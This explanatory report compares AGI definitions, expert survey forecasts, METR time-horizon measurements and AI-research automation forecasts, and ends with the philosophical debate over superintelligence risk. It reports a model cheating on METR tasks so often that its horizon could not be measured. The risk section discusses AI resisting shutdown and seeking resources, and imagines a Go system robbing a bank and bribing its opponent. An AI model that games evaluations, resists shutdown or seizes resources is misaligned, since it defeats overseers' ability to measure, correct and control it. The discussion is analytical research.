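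Much of the dispute fits this explanation. In 2018, when OpenAI published its charter, no AI system came close to meeting any of the definitions in the table, so it made little practical difference which one people had in mind. Turing's game, the charter's definition and Chollet's definition have hardly changed, yet the same model now satisfies some of them and not others. Brockman told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it hadn't happened that way at all.

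The meaning of AGI has become clearer, but for some people it has also changed. The $100 billion test, Marcus and Brundage's tasks and *A Definition of AGI* all appeared after language models had become good at conversation. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people redraw the boundary of real intelligence whenever a machine crosses it. Agüera y Arcas likewise thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

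Irving's explanation also doesn't cover the statements that started the argument, because Brockman and Huang didn't apply any definition of AGI to Astra. Some of the disagreement is about facts. If an eight-year-old can do tasks that Astra can't, as Walsh says, that would count against Astra under several definitions, and researchers could look for such tasks now.

Irving's point is more useful as a warning about forecasts. According to TechSpot, Altman and Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, had predicted AGI by 2030. If they meant what Agüera y Arcas means by the term, AGI had already arrived. Under the charter's definition, the prediction is still open, and nobody can settle it without first choosing the jobs, the workers and the year.

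## How two survey questions moved the expert forecast by 69 years

The largest surveys of AI researchers define a milestone in a sentence or two and ask when machines will reach it, rather than asking about AGI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run such a survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Researchers forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 when asked one version of the main question, and by 2116 when asked another that seems almost the same.

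### Every task and every occupation

The first version was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which arrives when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think "feasibility, not adoption." Both versions are performance definitions with a condition about cost.

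Grace and colleagues assigned the survey questions at random and got 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have held similar opinions on average, so the 69-year gap must come from the questions rather than the respondents.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The "50% year" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. These are the results from three surveys:

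| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

The gap between the 50% years was also large in earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so the 2023 result was not a fluke. The 10% years were only 10 years apart in 2023.

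### Why the order is odd

FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. A head teacher's job, for example, consists of tasks such as drawing up timetables, calming angry parents, hiring staff and deciding which of these can wait until tomorrow. FAOL might arrive earlier, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

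The survey's definition of FAOL treats an occupation as a kind of task. It describes machines that could "carry out the task better and more cheaply", where "the task" is an occupation.

The forecasts for single occupations have the same problem. Respondents expected machines to become better than people at every task before machines could fully replace surgeons or AI researchers. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no one person necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the averages can't both be right if "every task" is taken literally.

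Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. The two versions differed in several ways, so the possible causes are hard to separate, but the survey's other results make some more likely than others.

### Narrow tasks and physical work

Respondents may have thought of a "task" as something short and well specified. The survey also asked about 39 tasks, four per person, and many were like this, such as folding laundry, assembling a LEGO set or writing a simple sorting program. Respondents gave all but six of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who pictures "every task" as a long list of such items will expect machines to be able to do them all fairly soon. But an occupation also includes vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task.

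The survey asked about AI research both as a task and as an occupation. One task was to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents expected AI to do this before HLMI, but they expected full automation of the AI researcher's occupation after HLMI. Some delay makes sense, because writing one acceptable paper is easier than doing the whole job better than people do. Still, the delay suggests that respondents saw a large difference between a job and even its most demanding tasks.

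This difference appeared in practice when AI companies began testing their models on paid work. In autumn 2025, AI came close to matching professionals on GDPval's clearly specified tasks but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

Respondents may also have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. If so, the extra 69 years would mostly reflect how long they expected robotics to take. But several of the 39 tasks were plainly physical, including wiring a house and running a 5-kilometre race in a robot body.

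The survey also asked people in the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and arts, sports and media with 39. Few of these jobs depend mainly on manual skill, although surgery does. Computing may have come first because respondents were flattering their own profession, or because the question about AI researchers had put it in their minds. Either way, physical work doesn't seem to have been their main reason for choosing late dates.

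### Feasibility, hard cases and disruption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Some respondents may have pictured that, despite the instruction to think about feasibility, and allowed time for companies and governments to adopt the machines. This reading probably explains part of the gap at most, because to explain all of it, respondents would have to expect people to keep some jobs for about 70 years after machines could do them better and more cheaply.

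The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named one of the last occupations to become automatable and gave a date for that too. Machines can do all occupations only once they can do the hardest one, and these respondents had just been thinking about it. The HLMI group had no such prompt, and might well have given later dates if they had first had to name the last task that machines would master.

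Thinking about the hardest case is the right way to answer a question about "all" or "every", so the FAOL group may have answered more carefully. Even if this explanation is correct, 2116 isn't necessarily a more distorted answer than 2047.

Finally, only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics or a collapse in research. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers and, using the original method, put a 20% chance of FAOL at 2051. By then the chance of HLMI was already above 50%. To explain that gap alone, disruption would have to prevent or delay full automation in at least 60% of cases. Few people answering a question about jobs can have assumed that a major disruption before 2051 was more likely than not.

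The best-supported explanation therefore combines a narrow idea of what a task is with the prompt to think about the hardest occupation. AI Impacts could test this by giving some of the HLMI group the same preliminary questions, or by asking the same people about both milestones.

### Asking for a year or a probability

A second wording effect influenced all the survey's forecasts. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Both versions used the same definitions, and a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both.

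The group asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years away, in 2040, while the group asked for probabilities put it at 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

The gap between tasks and occupations is separate, because it appears whichever way the survey asked. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
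| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The raw answers also show that the averaging method didn't cause the gap, although it does affect the exact dates, especially for FAOL. People given fixed years were asked about nothing more than 50 years away, and their median estimate of the chance of FAOL within that time was 10%. So for about half of the FAOL group, everything after 2073 comes from extending a curve through three earlier points, and the year 2116 depends heavily on that curve's shape.

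Adamczewski found that opinion about FAOL was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents had probabilities near zero and another had probabilities near 100%. Averaging two such groups can produce 50% even if hardly anyone believes it, so the 2116 forecast doesn't mean that a typical researcher thought the odds would be even in that year.

### Which date people repeat

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This is a small sample, but the survey's organisers, AI Impacts, had also left out the FAOL date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), they led with the HLMI forecast and admitted "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL question.

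To prevent this, Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers with equal weight and takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than a single year.

The range is better than a single date and stops people from choosing whichever milestone suits them. But combining the answers makes sense only if the two questions are different wordings of the same question. If respondents thought one was about well-specified tasks and the other about whole jobs, 2073 is not a forecast for either. Employers and AI developers would learn more from the separate dates.

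### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

All these numbers are old. The 2023 respondents answered nearly a year before OpenAI released o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. That survey also predates most of the progress described in earlier sections.

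The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has a more recent panel of AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers. It questioned them in April and May 2026, together with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

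- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that would happen, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

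The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%, because 2050 is the year by which they expected half of an overall 80% chance to have accumulated. They gave 2065 as the year for three quarters of that chance, which makes 60%, so their overall forecast reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The question is also about when panellists will *agree* that a system is AGI, and people may go on disputing that for years after the system first meets the definition. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

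This standard is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, allows the machine to cost more than a person and lets the machine fail a tenth of the tasks. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after very rapid progress, yet its date is no earlier than the 2047 forecast for HLMI. This may be because its definition, like FAOL, makes people think about whole occupations. But its date is far earlier than the 2116 forecast for FAOL, which is consistent with physical work accounting for some of the gap. The comparison can't establish either explanation, because the panel, the year and the rest of the wording also differ.

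The panel's dates may be too late. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though only on the problems from one quarter. In the 2026 round, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new measurement put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that the experts are also wrong about occupations, but it is a reason not to treat 2050 as a cautious estimate.

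### Same definition, different experts

Forecasts also differ between groups that use the same definition. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, as Grace and colleagues note. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes 33 superforecasters who used the same definition in 2022 and gave only a 25% chance of such a system by 2048. Some of the difference is because they answered before ChatGPT came out, but the review adds that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

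The same review criticises the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too loose. It includes robotics, so an AI that could do any remote job might fail it. But it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. An office worker therefore can't use a forecast of 2031 under this definition to tell when AI will be able to take over her job.

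Economists surveyed in 2026 disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about when it would arrive, so agreement about the date would still leave a lot unsettled.

### What "experts expect AGI by 2047" can mean

In October 2023, AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2047 machines *could* do every task better and more cheaply than people, provided that nothing seriously disrupted science. A similar group of researchers gave 2116 when asked about occupations instead of tasks. An argument about jobs that quotes only the 2047 date relies on the less relevant question.

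These surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed than of what will happen. AI Impacts designed them carefully. It paid respondents, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people with strong views, and tested the questions on people who explained their thinking aloud. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The answers moved by 17 years when respondents were asked for a probability instead of a year, so they can't have come from settled beliefs about the date.

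Some conclusions hold under either wording. Even the FAOL group gave a 10% chance that machines could do every job by 2037, so a government that would prepare for a one-in-ten chance of such a change had reason to start in 2023. But a pension fund that needs to know whether most of today's 30-year-olds will work until they retire gets opposite answers from the two questions, and would first have to decide whether it is asking about tasks or jobs.

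## Task length and research automation as forecasting milestones

Survey respondents have to imagine machines that can do everything. Some forecasters instead choose a quantity they can measure today, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, and estimate when it will reach a given level. Their forecasts depend less on the definition of "human-level intelligence" and more on whether that quantity matters and will keep growing as it has.

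### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this kind in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can keep working. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

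METR first has people do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the length of a task if it has no reliable times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

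p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

- p is the chance that the model completes the task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which shows how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The formula gives 50% for a task exactly as long as the horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 80% horizon as about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

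A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 27 hours to a working year

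In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-year horizon after 22 months, in autumn 2028.

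Few employers would give a year's work to someone with a 50% chance of failing. If requiring 80% reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter, as it did for Opus 4.6, the starting point drops to 2.7 hours, and AI needs another 3.3 doublings, or 12 more months. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies by model. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, a gap that would add only nine months.

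The result is much more sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

| Target | Doubling time | 50% reliability | 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |

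These dates depend on the assumption that the pattern for tasks of about a day will continue for tasks of a year. Before the November update, none of the 228 tasks in METR's set was longer than 30 hours. METR expected 31 of them to take people at least eight hours, but had timed people on only five of those.

Forecasts made this way have done fairly well so far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

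### How reliable the figures are

When growth is this fast, even a large error in the current horizon moves the forecast date by only a few months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

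The choice of tasks has a bigger effect on the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 6.2 doublings, that difference adds up to seven months.

Part of the gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons may come from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve. When METR reviewed its statistical methods in March 2026, it tried counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record, but the curve became steeper, so its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

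Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those which take 30. He points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easy, but this doesn't tell us how hard the doublings between a day and a year will be.

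Cheating causes the largest uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that METR declined to endorse any estimate of its time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the lowest and highest estimates are more than 16 months of progress apart.

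### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR warns against this reading. The tasks behind the chart are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly involve software that a computer can check. Real work is messier, and METR has found that AI does worse on messy tasks and when people judge its work as a whole.

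Training methods give a reason to expect this weakness to last. Developers improve models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is possible, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way.

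METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

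The best reply is that AI may be worse at messy work but still improving at it. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, and the November update found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than for software but doubles just as often, it is only two years behind. This example is hypothetical, because nobody has measured horizons for most jobs.

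### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within one year. It forecasts three milestones:

- *Automated Coder*: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
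- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI can match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

All three are performance definitions. The first two depend on what a company would choose to give up, not on a test. The company would have to consider the whole job, including the vague responsibilities that benchmarks leave out. The definitions also rule out tools that need an operator, such as tractors, because a farm that dismissed all its workers would have nobody to drive them.

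But a company might keep AI over its engineers even if the AI isn't better at everything. The AI might write code quickly and cheaply all night, for example, while people would do a tenth of the work better. The choice is also hypothetical, because companies can have both, so forecasters need something measurable to predict which one a company would keep.

### From task length to speed-up

At first the group mainly used METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave earlier dates for an Automated Coder than their previous forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

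He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. No measurement could determine the required horizon, which the group came to see as a serious weakness of the method.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to forecast from *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They could roughly estimate the uplift that corresponded to an Automated Coder, but doubted that any finite time horizon did. They also disagreed with other forecasters about whether time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, which could change the forecast date enormously.

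Their simplest model assumes that the excess of the uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Raising the target from 20-fold to 32-fold adds less than four months.

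The current uplift is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4x on average in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The model gives spring 2030 if the current uplift is 1.04x.

Self-reports are weak evidence of the true speed-up. METR had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and its framing of the questions, and noted that people are poor at judging such effects. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate, but reply that a steady bias would not explain the growth from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, unless staff became more prone to exaggerate as AI became more impressive, but not of the starting point,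 which a steady bias would still inflate.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from 30 November 2026, METR gave each participant one of two Claude models and eight hours to make the same program run faster. Comparing the two groups' results shows how much more the better model helps, regardless of what participants believe about it.

The group combined uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue to make its overall forecasts in August. The median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

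### The November forecast

Less than three months later, they changed their minds because of a different measurement. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), METR estimated that the models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, or 1.9 times as many.

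METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is much more impressive than making *staff* 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster staff do not increase. In August, even Kokotajlo's model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

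Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

They supported the 2027 date with several extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good research directions gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that matched the 1.7x estimate, gave February 2027.

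This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because several of the methods rely on data from one company, and some on the same METR estimate. That estimate is also uncertain. METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the tests were. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 8%, which would be little reason to change a forecast.

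Outsiders also cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. For example, METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the published version omits the supporting evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss.

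METR's conclusion is somewhat easier to trust because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that the speed-up is harder to see in released models alone, where one could argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos Preview.

A deeper objection is that a point on such an index doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability, which Gregory Lewis argues is true of every measure of AI capability. If points have become easier to gain, the index could rise twice as fast even if capability did not. Most of the tests in the index also have checkable answers, so they have the same bias as METR's time horizons.

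Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) partly checked the group's record in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and later about 75%. By November they thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because the first compares a range of predictions with results so far, while the second compares the current acceleration with the scenario's.

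### What a sceptic about learning should accept

Someone who defines intelligence as learning ability, as Chollet does, has little reason to accept a time horizon as a measure of intelligence. METR doesn't subtract what a model knew beforehand, so practice on similar software raises the horizon just as quicker learning would. METR suggests comparing its task lengths with the time a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project would need. The measure therefore leaves out what people learn over months in a job.

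A one-year time horizon would be harder to dismiss as evidence that a model can learn. People who spend a working year, about 2,000 hours, on an unfamiliar project use much of that time to learn what they need. A model that succeeded at such projects must either have learned the material during the project or already been trained on it. A tester could rule out the second explanation by choosing projects in areas where nobody had worked before.

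The sceptic could accept that an Automated Coder had arrived and still deny that it was intelligent. A company could build one by retraining a model every few weeks on the company's code, and with enough training, even a model that learns slowly might replace the engineers.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would be much better evidence of learning, because research depends on results that were not in any training data. A researcher that did not learn from its experiments would keep repeating them. If AI also designed and ran the training of its successors, it would be part of the learner to which Chollet attributes intelligence. But the milestone would not show that AI learns as *efficiently* as people, because it sets no limit on data or computing power.

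Top-Expert-Dominating AI would satisfy the sceptic only if "virtually all cognitive tasks" includes learning an unfamiliar skill with as little practice as a talented person needs. The definition doesn't specify whether it does.

Learning ability also matters to the forecast. If horizons have grown because companies train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, growth could slow once research depends on scarce or ambiguous results. Models have designed useless evaluations for METR, which is some evidence for this. But a sceptic who expects such a slowdown needs evidence about AI research, because the definition alone can't show that an AI company will still need its human researchers at the end of 2027.

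## What "intelligence" means in the argument for risk from superintelligence

The automation of AI research matters to safety as well as to forecasting. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that machines able to design better machines would soon be beyond human control. The usual version of the argument owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky:

1. Machines will exceed human intelligence.
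2. Those machines will improve themselves or build better successors, and leave human intelligence far behind.
3. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
4. Almost any final goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and resist shutdown.
5. So a *superintelligence*, a machine far more intelligent than any person, could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction.

"Intelligence" may mean different things at different steps of the argument. If it does, the conclusion might not follow even if all four premises are true.

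### What each premise requires

The claim that machines will exceed human intelligence is about general competence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". He left open how it would work and whether it would be conscious. Breadth is essential to the argument, since AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but is no danger to anyone.

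The premise about self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His machine excels at every intellectual activity, but the argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that could do nothing except AI research would start the same process, as long as the systems it designed were better at other things too.

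In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the premise more precisely. His *proportionality thesis* is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations.

Bostrom named the third premise the *orthogonality thesis* in 2012 because he pictured intelligence and goals as axes of a graph, at right angles to each other. On this thesis, a machine with any level of intelligence could have any goal, so even a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Here he took intelligence to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding means to whatever end one has. Legg and Hutter's definition is similar, since it measures success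 at goals that come from outside the agent.

The thesis is only that such combinations are possible in principle. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, warns that people defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

The fourth premise is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. The thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, gaining resources and becoming more capable, help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". To act on this reasoning, a machine has to realise that people might switch it off, and it has to find a way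 to stop them. That takes wide knowledge of the world, so this premise also requires the machine to have general competence.

The conclusion requires something that none of these definitions mentions, which is enough power to overcome human opposition.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce it to two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think the first is about *general* intelligence, which is like the human kind only greater, and the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. General intelligence may include the instrumental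 kind, but then the orthogonality thesis is true only of the instrumental part.

They try to repair the argument by taking "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals, including on moral grounds, and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of time. A machine that greatly exceeds people at all kinds of thinking should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis would need new arguments.

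Müller and Cannon's other attempt uses instrumental intelligence throughout. A chess program considers moves and has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its power supply and its opponent's psychology, which they describe as widening the frame of the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps deciding which goals matter now and may lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general would stop before questioning its final goal.

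They illustrate the problem with an imagined successor to AlphaGo. In the usual argument, this system can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, yet it apparently can't work out that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume the system can do the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

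### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

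He allows for exceptions. In one example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine works out that switching goals leads to more paperclips, so it agrees.

Häggström also answers the point about arbitrary lines. A superintelligence can consider any thought that people can, but it won't necessarily conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing all humans leads to fewer wins at Go, the Go machine will correctly judge the sentence false. If it means that killing all humans reduces the amount of pleasure in the world, the machine may judge it true and not care.

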